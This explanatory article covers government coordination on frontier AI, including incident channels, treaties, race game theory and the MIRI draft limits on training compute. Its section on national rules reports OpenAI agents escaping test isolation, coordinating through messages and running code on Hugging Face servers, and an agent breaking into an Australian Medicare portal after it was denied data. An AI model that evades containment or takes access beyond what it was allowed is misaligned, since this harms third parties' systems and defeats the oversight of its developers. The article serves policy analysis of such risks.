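# Government coordination on advanced AI and the leaders needed to make it happen

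## What governments would be coordinating

Governments coordinate on advanced AI when they adjust what they do about the technology in response to what other governments do or promise. Coordination can range from one government warning another to a treaty with inspectors. It concerns frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. The same underlying model can write software, answer a chemistry question and search government websites for health statistics, so a government cannot easily separate dangerous products from harmless ones.

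The Trump administration prefers the term "super intelligence", or SI, for advanced AI in general. This is easily confused with "superintelligence", one word, which researchers use to mean AI far more capable than humans in nearly every field. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* reports that, according to the White House, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in September 2026 to use the administration's term. The Chinese foreign ministry's account still used "AI".

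### Who builds frontier AI, and with what

A company makes a frontier model by training it on vast amounts of text and other data, using a very large number of specialised chips. Training produces a file of numbers, called the model's parameters or weights. Anyone who has the file and enough chips can run the model without the company's help.

Training takes compute, meaning chips, the data centres that house them and the electricity that powers them. The best-known chip supplier is Nvidia, an American company that needs a US government licence to sell its more powerful processors to China. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* names the H200 as the most advanced Nvidia chip that Chinese buyers can obtain under licence. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent thinks China's own chips are "probably many years behind", though he represents the government that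 imposes the restrictions.

Researchers are scarce too. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023), a paper on what global bodies for AI might do, says one drawback of a joint international research project is that it would draw safety researchers away from the leading companies. As for money, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, held the biggest initial share offering in history in November 2026, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*.

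Few organisations can pay for all this. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that on 3 December 2026 US officials met the companies that had signed a White House accord on AI: SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. Nvidia's main business is chips, while the other five train their own large general-purpose models. Those five and a handful of Chinese developers, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, make up nearly all the companies at or near the frontier, though the exact count depends on how "near" is defined. Nearly all of them answer to either the US or the Chinese government. Even Google DeepMind, based in London, has an American parent. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote on 30 November that the American companies are "rarely more than a few months apart".

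### Why one country's rules may not protect it

Even if a country passes strict rules for every AI company on its soil, a model trained elsewhere can harm its people. Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* observes that a company may build a system in one country, host it in a second and serve users everywhere, under different rules in each place. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* concludes that national regulation may therefore fail to manage the risks even inside the state that adopts it. Two incidents in 2026 gave concrete examples of this problem.

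In July, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack software, using isolated virtual computers meant to keep the models off the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, got around the isolation, left one another messages on an internal server and searched other companies' machines for help with the test. One of those companies was Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets. Between 11 and 13 July, the agents ran code on 41 of its production machines and downloaded four private code repositories, according to *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents* (Avcioglu, 2026). VOA, the American state-funded broadcaster, cites Reuters in reporting that nearly 700 agents took part. OpenAI disclosed its role on 21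 July.

That incident involved two American companies, but the other crossed a border. It happened a month earlier and became public two months later. An OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards of the company's public models was assigned to research medical spending. In the early hours of 19 June, Australian time, after failing to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, it broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from documents tabled in parliament. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August. OpenAI told Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, on 10 September, 83 days after the breach, by emailing an address for tips from the public. The agency noticed the email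 the next day. The prime minister's office and the national cyber security officials learned of it nine days after OpenAI sent it.

The damage was slight. The portal held only aggregated figures on healthcare use, as Defence Minister Richard Marles explained in Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), and OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records. But an Australian law on the sale of AI products could not have prevented the breach, because both incidents happened in testing, before any customer had the system. Australian inspectors also had no authority inside an American company's test environment.

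Australia could still have done a good deal alone. Maurice Chiodo, a mathematician at Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, argued that policymakers should first enforce existing laws against breaking into computers. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese wanted to know why the government's own systems had missed the intrusion. Better defences would protect the portal against both human and AI intruders, but Australia would still depend on OpenAI or the US government for early notice from the country where the tests take place.

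Models also spread beyond the companies that make them. Once a model's weights are stolen or released, nobody can recall them, and they work as well in a country with no AI law as in one with a strict law. The United States and nine partners promised in November to act together against the theft and smuggling of sensitive AI technology, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). Some developers choose to release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. The open-weight lag is the time between a frontier company reaching a capability and the release of a downloadable model that matches it.

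In August 2026 OpenAI expected that many outside models, including open-source ones, would "soon reach comparable capabilities" to the models that had escaped its tests, but it gave no figure for the lag and was explaining its own accident. Falling training costs are a reason to expect the gap to keep closing on any given capability. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* cites estimates that the compute cost of training a model to a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. At that rate, a model that costs $100 million to train today would cost $10 million in two years and $1 million in four. The estimates date from 2023, and the rate may have changed since. If it has roughly held, a government that restrains the handful of companies now at the frontier gains time to prepare, but must then deal with many more developers in more countries.

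One country's rules can also affect people who had no say in them. In June 2026, a US government directive required Anthropic to block foreign nationals from using two of its models. Biometric Update reports that Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone for 18 days.

### National coordination, international coordination and uniform rules

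"Coordination" has several meanings. National coordination takes place within one state, among its agencies, legislators and companies. OpenAI's email took nine days to reach the prime minister's office in Canberra. That delay was a failure of national coordination, and no agreement with Washington would have shortened it. International coordination takes place between states, when one government acts or holds back because of what another does or promises.

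Uniform rules are laws or standards with the same content in several countries, and they don't require a shared purpose or a mutual promise. Two parliaments may adopt the same technical standard because it lowers exporters' costs, and either can drop it the next year without breaking its word to the other. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* separates harmonising regulation from managing geopolitical risks in its table of what international bodies might do. The first would require a body to set standards and help countries apply them, while the second would require it to monitor compliance and control inputs such as chips.

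Governments can therefore coordinate while their laws stay different. According to Biometric Update, Federico Fusco of Alfaisal University compared preventive rules on powerful models in the United States, the European Union and Saudi Arabia and found that they differed in scope, legal force and enforcement. These differences are a nuisance for companies, but they would not stop one of these governments from warning another about a runaway agent, provided each had some way of finding out about it.

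### Degrees of coordination

Governments give up least when they only exchange views on which risks worry them and what they are doing at home. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told VOA that this "risk conversation" is the easiest step for Washington and Beijing. An informal UN General Assembly meeting on responsible AI, due on 15 December 2026, is another exchange of this kind.

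Warning one another of incidents would take more groundwork. An incident channel is an agreed line through which one government tells another of a dangerous AI event. Paul Triolo, a China and technology specialist at the advisory firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge, told VOA that each government must first require its own large AI companies to report serious incidents. The two governments must also agree on a threshold for passing the news on, and staff the line with people who have technical training. The threshold is hard to set. Triolo thought a likely trigger would be an agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an attack that shuts down a hospital. The Medicare breach would have led to a warning under Triolo's threshold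 but probably not under Chan's.

Governments could agree on common tests for whether a model is dangerous, for example by measuring how much it would help someone attack a power grid. Bessent said in November that he expected Washington and Beijing to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. Al Bayan's *العالم أمام نقطة تحول.. بريطانيا تسعى لكبح تطور الذكاء الاصطناعي* reports that Britain wants to lend the expertise of its AI Security Institute, a government body, to other countries so that they can evaluate models independently of the companies. Sharing a test does not oblige governments to act on a bad result.

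Agreed prohibitions do create such an obligation, at least on paper. In November 2026 Trump and Xi reached an understanding that humans must always have a part in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that the understanding appeared in no written statement after the talks. Neither government has explained publicly how it would work. They still have to decide which operations count as major and how much human participation is enough. Until they do, two generals could act quite differently and both claim to comply.

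The most demanding degree of coordination is a verified limit, which combines a ceiling on some activity with verification, or ways to check that each party is keeping the agreement. States might forbid training runs above a set amount of computation and let inspectors see the data centres. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* predicted that adequate monitoring across major geopolitical divides would be "highly difficult", though it allowed that the safety of advanced systems could be a shared interest of the great powers. Chan calls an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Trump rejects the aim itself. He told the November summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" because such rules would destroy the technology's potential. But he also said that "we have to watch it", and his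 administration has agreed to the less demanding kinds of coordination.

States do not have to move through these degrees in order. Trump and Xi had their understanding on military AI while the September incident channel was still not operating, according to the latest reports from mid-November.

### Treaties, declarations and commitments

Agreements differ in how firmly they bind governments, as well as in how much they require. A treaty is a written agreement that binds states under international law, usually after each has ratified it by its own constitutional procedure. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of European states, has drawn one up on AI, human rights and democracy. A political declaration is a joint statement of intent that creates no legal duty. The San Francisco Declaration, the promise against theft and smuggling that the United States and its nine partners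 made in November, is one example. A signatory that ignored it would lose reputation and goodwill. A voluntary commitment is a public promise that carries no legal penalty if broken, and both governments and companies can make one.

A legally binding agreement can require less than a voluntary one. A treaty may only oblige its members to meet once a year and talk, while signatories to the voluntary White House accord have agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026. Speed also matters, because a company can develop a new model in months and governments usually take longer than that to negotiate and ratify a treaty.

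As of 4 December 2026, no government has accepted a verified international limit on frontier AI. The United States and China so far have a dialogue, a spoken understanding on military decisions, and an incident channel still in preparation. Britain, which takes over the presidency of the G20 group of large economies this month, hopes to have a pact on human control of AI ready for the group's Manchester summit in November 2027. The pact is still only a proposal, and Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* relays a Politico report that private talks, but no major step, are expected at the handover in Miami.

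## Whether governments need one another in order to hold back

A common explanation for the lack of limits on frontier AI is that no government can risk slowing down first. The argument is that faster development raises the risk of a catastrophe, but a state that slows down alone loses ground to its rival. Each state will therefore slow down only if the other does, so the two need an agreement. This conclusion depends on every step of the argument, and politicians, company heads and researchers dispute each one.

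More than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement that follows much the same reasoning. It appeared on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack on Hugging Face. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the blogger thezvi, reproduces the full text. The signatories wrote that AI companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that progress might then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the systems. They also wrote that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down by itself. They did not ask for a slowdown now, but they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing, or deliberately controlling how fast the most capable systems improve.

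Senior executives also signed the statement, Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. They included Anthropic's Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and both companies endorsed it. By one rough count, the signatories made up 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. The technology site The Decoder points out that the signatories disagree with one another. Micah Carroll of OpenAI thinks the world may soon need a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban, while a colleague who signed as "viemccoy" opposes stopping at all.

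### Speed and the risk of catastrophe

In his 12 September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gives two reasons for thinking that AI is moving too fast. One is recursive self-improvement, in which AI does a growing share of the work of building its successor. He believes this has sped up progress drastically since the summer. The other is the Hugging Face attack. He fears that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of more capable agents with the same faults could use a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, to take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This forecast is the personal judgement of the head of a company that builds such agents, who has better information than most people but also a commercial interest.

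Faster AI development raises the risk only if safety research takes time that cannot be shortened. Amodei thinks a slowdown in 2023 would have achieved little, because the models of that time were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world, and researchers would have learned little about the dangers by studying them. Current models do show the relevant faults, so he thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk if researchers use it well.

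Some people doubt the danger. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced* reports scepticism about how near self-improvement is. The Blaze's *America doesn't need Dario Amodei's permission to build* (2026) recalls that OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2 in 2019, when Amodei was its research director, for fear that people would use it to produce fake news and spam. GPT-2 now looks primitive, and it caused no catastrophe. One overcautious warning is weak evidence about a different system seven years later, but it is a fair reason to ask for specifics.

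Others think the danger is too great for a slower pace to help. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, quoted by thezvi, thinks security measures and oversight would be of little use once machines seriously begin to improve themselves. If he is right, a year spent on better security would be wasted, and the only safe choice would be not to build such machines.

### What a country loses by slowing alone

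The usual fear is that if American companies slowed down, Chinese ones would keep their pace and overtake them. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* tests this with estimates of how much Chinese developers depend on American progress. Epoch, a research organisation that tracks AI, finds that Chinese models have trailed the US frontier by about seven months on average, counting from public release. The ChinaTalk article suggests adding two months to that figure, because American companies often keep their best models in-house for months.

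IFP, a US think tank, estimates the American lead from compute instead. The top American companies have roughly 16 times as much compute as their Chinese competitors. Past growth in capability with compute suggests that this advantage alone should produce a lead of about 13 months. IFP estimates that Chinese companies recover about 6.5 of those months through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The remaining 6.5 months is close to what Epoch measured, but the evidence on distillation is scarce, so the agreement may be partly luck.

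ChinaTalk compares the Chinese companies to a cyclist who rides in the leader's slipstream. They copy outputs, buy training material more cheaply a few months later, and adopt techniques that others have already proven. If American companies held each new model back for six more months of safety tests, their Chinese competitors would lose about six months of new models to learn from, and the gap between the best systems might hardly change. If the compute that American companies may use were restricted, they would lose a sizable part of their lead, though ChinaTalk does not expect them to lose all of it.

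An American slowdown would slow China only as long as Chinese developers can draw on American models. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its new safeguards have cut the data that distillers harvest by 90 to 99%, although it expects attackers to find ways round them. If the safeguards hold, the American lead should grow, but a later American slowdown would do less to slow China.

It is also unclear what a country loses when it loses its lead. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues. But he asks which capabilities count, how large a lead must be to matter, and how a slightly better model would produce military domination. The newsletter ChinAI draws on the history of electricity, which changed armed forces over decades, mainly through communication, transport and logistics. It allows that AI could be different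 if recursive self-improvement speeds everything up.

That exception matters because people who expect rapid self-improvement have the strongest reason both to want a slowdown and to fear slowing down alone. Both reasons are weaker for people who expect AI to spread gradually, as electricity did.

### Restraint without a partner

Some restraint happens without any agreement. OpenAI paused training after the Hugging Face attack, as Sam Altman, its chief executive, acknowledged in Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Anthropic already holds itself to a 14-day version of a "speed limit" on self-improvement, according to Michael Parekh's *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* (2026). These are small steps by companies, measured in days or weeks, but they show that it is too strong to say one side will hold back only if its rival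 does.

A government with a big enough lead might be able to hold back much more on its own. In *America First*, mtslive says only one country can produce a frontier model and asks whether the United States could therefore pace AI by itself. On this view, people think coordination is needed because they mistakenly believe China might otherwise overtake the United States. ChinaTalk also concludes that the United States could regulate without necessarily needing a deal.

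The United States' lead over China is about seven to nine months, though, which may be too short to provide the extra year or two Amodei hopes for. If China also slowed somewhat, the lead would provide more time, but nobody knows how much. Amodei himself says that pacing within democracies "will be limited by the lead" their companies hold.

Politicians may also never feel that they have months to spare. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian reports asking people in Washington how far ahead would be far enough, and no one had a clear answer. She thinks they keep finding new reasons to feel threatened. One is that China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, although advanced chips and memory, not electricity, limit its AI. Another is that Chinese researchers are going home, yet 87 of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at US institutions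 in 2019 still did in 2025. If Qian is right, a longer lead won't by itself lead the US to hold back.

A lead in AI also doesn't protect a country from accidents in the country behind it. If a Chinese model broke out of a test, the United States would depend on Chinese precautions, much as Australia depended on American ones in the Medicare breach.

### Two games with numbers

Game theory shows what kind of agreement the two sides would need. Suppose each of two states can either restrain its AI development or race. In the table, the first number in each pair is the payoff to the state choosing the row, and the second is its rival's. Higher numbers are better.

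| Game | State's choice | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Restrain | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | Race | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |
| Stag hunt | Restrain | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| Stag hunt | Race | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, a state whose rival holds back gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If the rival races, the state gets 2 by racing and 1 by holding back. Racing is better either way, so both states race and get 2, although both would prefer the 3 they would get if neither raced.

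With these payoffs, a state does better by racing even if it is certain that its rival will hold back. If the rival holds back with probability *p*, restraint yields 3*p* + 1(1 − *p*) = 1 + 2*p* on average, and racing yields 4*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + 2*p*, which is 1 point more whatever *p* is. An agreement therefore has to change the payoffs, for instance with a penalty. If a state caught cheating loses 2 points, restraint becomes the better choice once the chance of being caught is above one half.

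Repetition can also change the states' incentives. Suppose each state holds back until the other races, then races in every later round. A state that races first gains 1 point now but loses 1 point in every later round, so holding back is the better choice if it values each round at least half as much as the one before. The threat of retaliation fails if a single round of racing can settle the contest permanently, as some people expect with self-improving AI.

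The stag hunt takes its name from hunters who can catch a stag only together, while each can catch a hare alone. If *p* is the probability that the rival restrains, the expected payoff is now 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*) = 1 + 3*p* for restraint and 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + *p* for racing. Restraint is therefore at least as good as racing when *p* is at least 1/2. A state that gives its rival a 60% chance of restraint expects 2.8 from restraining and 2.6 from racing. At 40%, it expects 2.2 from restraining and 2.4 from racing, so it races. Two states can both want mutual restraint and still race because each misjudges the other. Visits, explanations and visible preparations could be enough to persuade them to restrain, without any penalty for racing.

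The worse it is to be left behind, the more trust restraint requires. If a lone restrainer gets 0 instead of 1, the required trust rises from 1/2 to 2/3. A large lead lowers it. If the leader got 2.5 for restraining while its rival raced, restraint would be its best choice whatever the rival did, which is mtslive's argument in numbers.

Which game the United States and China are in depends largely on how dangerous they think racing is for the racer. In a prisoner's dilemma where racing alone is worth 4 and mutual restraint is worth 3, suppose that a state racing alone also risks a disaster that leaves it with nothing. If it puts that risk above one in four, the expected value of racing alone falls below 3, and it would rather restrain as long as its rival does too. If both states see the risk this way, they are in a stag hunt. Shared evidence about the dangers can therefore change what each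 government wants, which promises cannot do.

### Formal models of a race

The tables allow only two choices. *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models a range of choices. Several teams compete to build the first transformative AI. Each has a level of skill and chooses how much of its effort to spend on safety, from 0 to 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus safety wins. If the winner chose safety *s*, its AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone. A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 0 in a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival wins safely, where *e* is the level of enmity between teams. At *e* = 1, a team considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

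Suppose two teams know each other's skill and the leader is ahead by *d*. If the leader's safety is *s*, the follower must cut its own to just below *s* − *d* to overtake, and it then wins safely with about that probability. If it stays behind, its expected payoff is *s*(1 − *e*), where *e* is the enmity between the teams. It stays behind as long as *s*(1 − *e*) ≥ *s* − *d*, which simplifies to *s* ≤ *d*/*e*. The leader can therefore keep its safety as high as its lead divided by the enmity, up to the maximum of 1, without being overtaken. With a lead of 0.3 and full enmity, safety is 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70%. Either halving the enmity or doubling the lead raises safety to 0.6 and cuts the chance of disaster to 40%.

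That formula captures much of the policy dispute. Anthropic wants democracies to secure a "commanding lead" over China by 2028 to avoid a destabilising neck-and-neck race, and in the model two equally skilled enemies do spend nothing on safety. But a policy that increases the lead and the enmity by the same proportion gains nothing.

Armstrong and his co-authors also found that extra teams can increase the danger, especially when taking risks matters more than skill. More surprisingly, the danger also grows as teams know more about their own and one another's capabilities. Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager re-examined that result in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2023). They too compared unknown, private and public capabilities, but in their model a small advantage improves a competitor's chance of winning without guaranteeing victory.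 They found that the effect of information depends on how close the competitors are and how decisive a small lead is.

Both models concern information about capabilities, while the stag hunt depends on information about intentions, so they don't show that openness is bad in general. A government could tell its rival which precautions it takes without revealing how good its best AI model is. The models also simplify by assuming a single finish line and competitors that cannot negotiate, punish one another or change course halfway, all of which real governments can do.

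### Amodei, Trump and Beijing

Amodei wants both a longer lead and less hostility, though he puts the lead first. His September plan starts with outside evaluators who work inside each company with the same access as an employee. Anthropic committed to that step immediately. AI companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he would meanwhile keep restrictions on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment for China, protection against model theft, and measures against unauthorised distillation.

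In his November sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states must not build it first and because he believes companies can build it safely. He also proposes a law with speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. His critics think his company contributes to the problem it warns about. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi objects that a safety-minded developer that stays at the front of the race induces others to race too.

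Trump rejects the slowdown because he fears it would let China overtake the United States. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026), citing Reuters, reports him saying that the United States is ahead of China and must stay there, since "whoever wins AI wins". Two days after Amodei's first essay, Trump called efforts to slow AI a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China eclipse the United States. In game-theory terms, he sees a prisoner's dilemma with a very large prize for the winner. He has agreed to an incident channel, but that does little to slow the country in the lead.

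Beijing objected to the terms. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance, according to The Korea Times' *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China* (2026). The state-run newspaper *Global Times* called Amodei's essay a "Cold War playbook". *China Daily*, also state-run, suggested that American companies were trying to blunt China's advance, win favourable policy at home and keep investors enthusiastic. But it also called for the two countries to cooperate "where neither can manage the consequences alone", according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development*.

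The Chinese complaint fits the games too. The tables give both sides the same reward for mutual restraint, but a slowdown that kept the chip restrictions would hold China in second place. If China's reward for mutual restraint in the stag hunt were 2.5 instead of 4, it would do better to race even if it fully trusted its rival to hold back. The chip restrictions help Amodei by giving American companies time to slow down, but they also give China a reason to refuse to slow down with them.

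### Whether China is running the same race

An agreement to stop racing for superintelligence would achieve little if only one side were racing. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, from November 2025, describes China's plan as "fast follow". China would spend about ten years catching up in chip production, accept models one or two years behind in the meantime, and use its industrial strength to put AI into robots, drones and missile targeting. The author thinks Chinese leaders don't really believe in superintelligence or recursive self-improvement, because they would otherwise worry more about the gap.

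That would explain why a state so ready to suppress possible harms has not slowed AI already, a puzzle Hanania raises in *Why Is China Not Freaking Out about AGI?* It also weakens the case for a treaty, since a country that is only following doesn't need a promise from the leading country before it can slow down, and the leading country can set much of the pace.

But a follower also reaches the dangerous capabilities eventually, and has to handle them then. Chinese official thinking may also be changing. China's standards authority, working with its internet regulator, has said that the country must monitor AI development because the technology may go beyond human control. Chen Yixin, a senior security official, warned in September that AI in the hands of hostile forces could threaten political security and critical infrastructure. He was more worried about foreign powers than about losing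 control of AI, which is a reason to compete as well as to talk.

### Lost benefits and concentrated power

Joint limits would do harm even if both sides kept them, because people who die during a delay can't benefit from treatments that arrive later. Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years, and the hosts of ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* discuss how much an eighteen-month pause would set back cancer cures.

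The usual reply is that a catastrophe would do far more harm than a delay. Suppose AI's benefits were the same in each of the next fifty years and a catastrophe would end all of them. A one-year delay would then lose a fiftieth of the benefits, so it is worthwhile if it cuts the chance of catastrophe by about two percentage points. Someone who thinks the whole risk is smaller than that should refuse the delay. The reply therefore depends on the disputed claim that going slower makes AI safer.

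Limits can also entrench whoever is already ahead. The Blaze argues that large firms absorb compliance costs more easily than newcomers and have more influence over common standards. It also fears that foreign governments, which the US Constitution does not bind, could bring speech restrictions into a multinational regime. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) takes a nearly opposite view of government. He welcomes regulation and thinks an unrestrained race would produce the worst outcomes, but he does not trust the industry to police itself. Anthropic was ahead in that race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei proposed slowing it down.

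Racing can also concentrate power. Altman sees two major risks in AI: loss of control, and too much power in the hands of one person or company. A company whose AI improved itself faster than anyone could follow would be a clear case of the second. An agreement on tests or training runs also doesn't have to cover what a model may say. The Blaze itself asks that any agreement preserve the First Amendment, and American negotiators could write that condition into the text. Protecting newcomers is harder, because a limit on the most capable systems would favor the companies that already have them, no matter who drafted it.

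## What an agreement could commit governments to

How much an agreement favours the leading companies depends on what it restricts. A shared test adds some time and expense for a new company, but a ceiling on the size of training runs could stop that company from ever matching the models that others trained before the ceiling took effect. Researchers and campaigners have proposed both, along with several measures in between.

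### Common tests before release

The mildest proposal is for governments to agree on how a company must test a new model before releasing it. Even people who want much more would begin there. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), that could halt progress at the frontier for decades. The immediate steps it recommends include working with China on common standards for testing whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon.

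Only countries with frontier developers would need to join, which in practice means the United States and China first. The duty would apply each time a company was ready to release a model. The agreement could last as long as both sides found it useful, since neither would give up much by staying or leaving.

Governments that agree on a shared test would also need to decide what happens when a model fails it. In *Coordinated Pausing* (2023), Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett suggested a procedure for companies. A developer whose model showed a dangerous capability would pause the work that led to it and notify its competitors, who would pause similar work. They would all resume once they had adequate safeguards. Governments could adopt the same procedure, which would disrupt little as long as every model passed. But it would give everyone who might have to pause a reason to prefer an easy test.

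A check at release would also have come too late to stop the attack on Hugging Face or the Medicare breach. To prevent such incidents, governments would have to require tests before a company lets a new model act on its own, even internally.

### Prohibited uses and behaviours

In September 2025 more than 200 prominent people, including Nobel laureates and leading AI researchers, published the Global Call for AI Red Lines. They asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things AI must never do or be used for, and to enforce the agreement. They left the exact list to governments, but their examples include giving AI control of nuclear weapons and letting AI systems copy themselves without human permission. The deadline is less than four weeks away, and the closest governments have come is the unwritten understanding between Trump and Xi on military decisions.

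A red line would have no planned end and would ideally bind every state. Bans on uses of AI are the easier kind of red line to promise, because they often concern a government's own conduct. In the first stage of the plan by Scher and colleagues, the American and Chinese leaders would pledge not to be the first to launch AI-driven cyberattacks on power grids, financial systems, healthcare networks or elections. A government would be unlikely to break this pledge by accident.

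A company, on the other hand, could cross a line about behaviour without meaning to, because it may discover that a model can copy itself only after training it. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit AI by what it can do, but they point out that nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, adds that nobody has yet defined levels of capability in a way that would withstand deliberate evasion. Both papers therefore focus on the amount of computation used in training, which a government can measure in advance.

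### A framework first, protocols later

Governments that can't yet agree on what to prohibit could still agree on a process for deciding. In 2024 the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, proposed a Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges. The convention would set out common aims, such as sharing the benefits of AI and managing its global risks, and separate protocols would contain the specific duties. Nearly every state could join the convention, while a protocol on a subject such as large training runs could start with the few countries that carry them out.

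In the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, states mainly committed to researching which restrictions were appropriate. The Montreal Protocol set binding restrictions two years later. Finke notes that no state that ratified either treaty has ever left, although both allow withdrawal.

With this design, a state takes on a real duty only when it ratifies a protocol, and each protocol can have its own duration and exit terms. The drawback is that limits have to wait while states negotiate the protocols. Ozone depletion was slow and roughly linear, as Finke says, while AI development is fast and exponential. Two years of talks without limits in place would take about as much time as Amodei hopes to gain by slowing down.

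### The MIRI draft: limits on training

The MIRI draft, published in November 2025, would impose restrictions from the start. It bans states from developing superintelligence, which it defines as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Because no inspector could safely test a model against that definition, the draft presumes that any unauthorised development beyond its limits is aimed at superintelligence.

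The draft agreement measures training in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual calculations a chip performs. It bans any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. A developer planning a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would have to report it in advance, give officials supervised access to the code and data, and use only techniques on an approved list. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing. Anyone could train a model with less than 10²² FLOP without asking permission. The draft caps further training of existing models at 10²³ FLOP.

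The draft would ban training runs smaller than some that companies have already done. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and in mid-2025 between 50 and 100 existing models were over the limit. People could keep using these models, partly because the weights of many are already public. The draft sets a low limit because nobody knows how large a training run must be to produce something dangerous. It cites as a precedent the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which required the United States and other naval powers to scrap dozens of capital ships.

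### The MIRI draft: chips and research

A limit on training would be hard to enforce if governments didn't know where the chips were. Each state would have 120 days to find every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips and bring it into a declared facility, where inspectors could monitor its use. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so very few individuals own that many. Large data centres could stay where they are and remain privately owned. Owners of smaller clusters might have to move them into a larger facility and use them remotely. Factories could keep making AI chips as long as officials could track each one.

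The figure of 16 chips follows from the training limits. Running at half their top speed in a low-precision number format, 16 H100s perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per second. At that rate they reach 10²² FLOP in 7.3 days but need two years to reach 10²⁴. Someone with an unmonitored cluster could therefore do a small training run in secret, but a forbidden one would take too long to be practical.

This works only as long as algorithms don't improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, in a little over four years a run of 10²² FLOP would achieve what takes 10²⁴ today, and the unmonitored cluster could finish it in a week.

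The draft therefore also restricts research on better methods for training general-purpose AI, methods for training across scattered chips, more efficient AI chips, and advances in making them. States would have to stop their researchers from pursuing, funding, publishing or teaching the prohibited parts of this work. Work on specific applications such as medical diagnosis, drug discovery and climate modelling would remain unrestricted.

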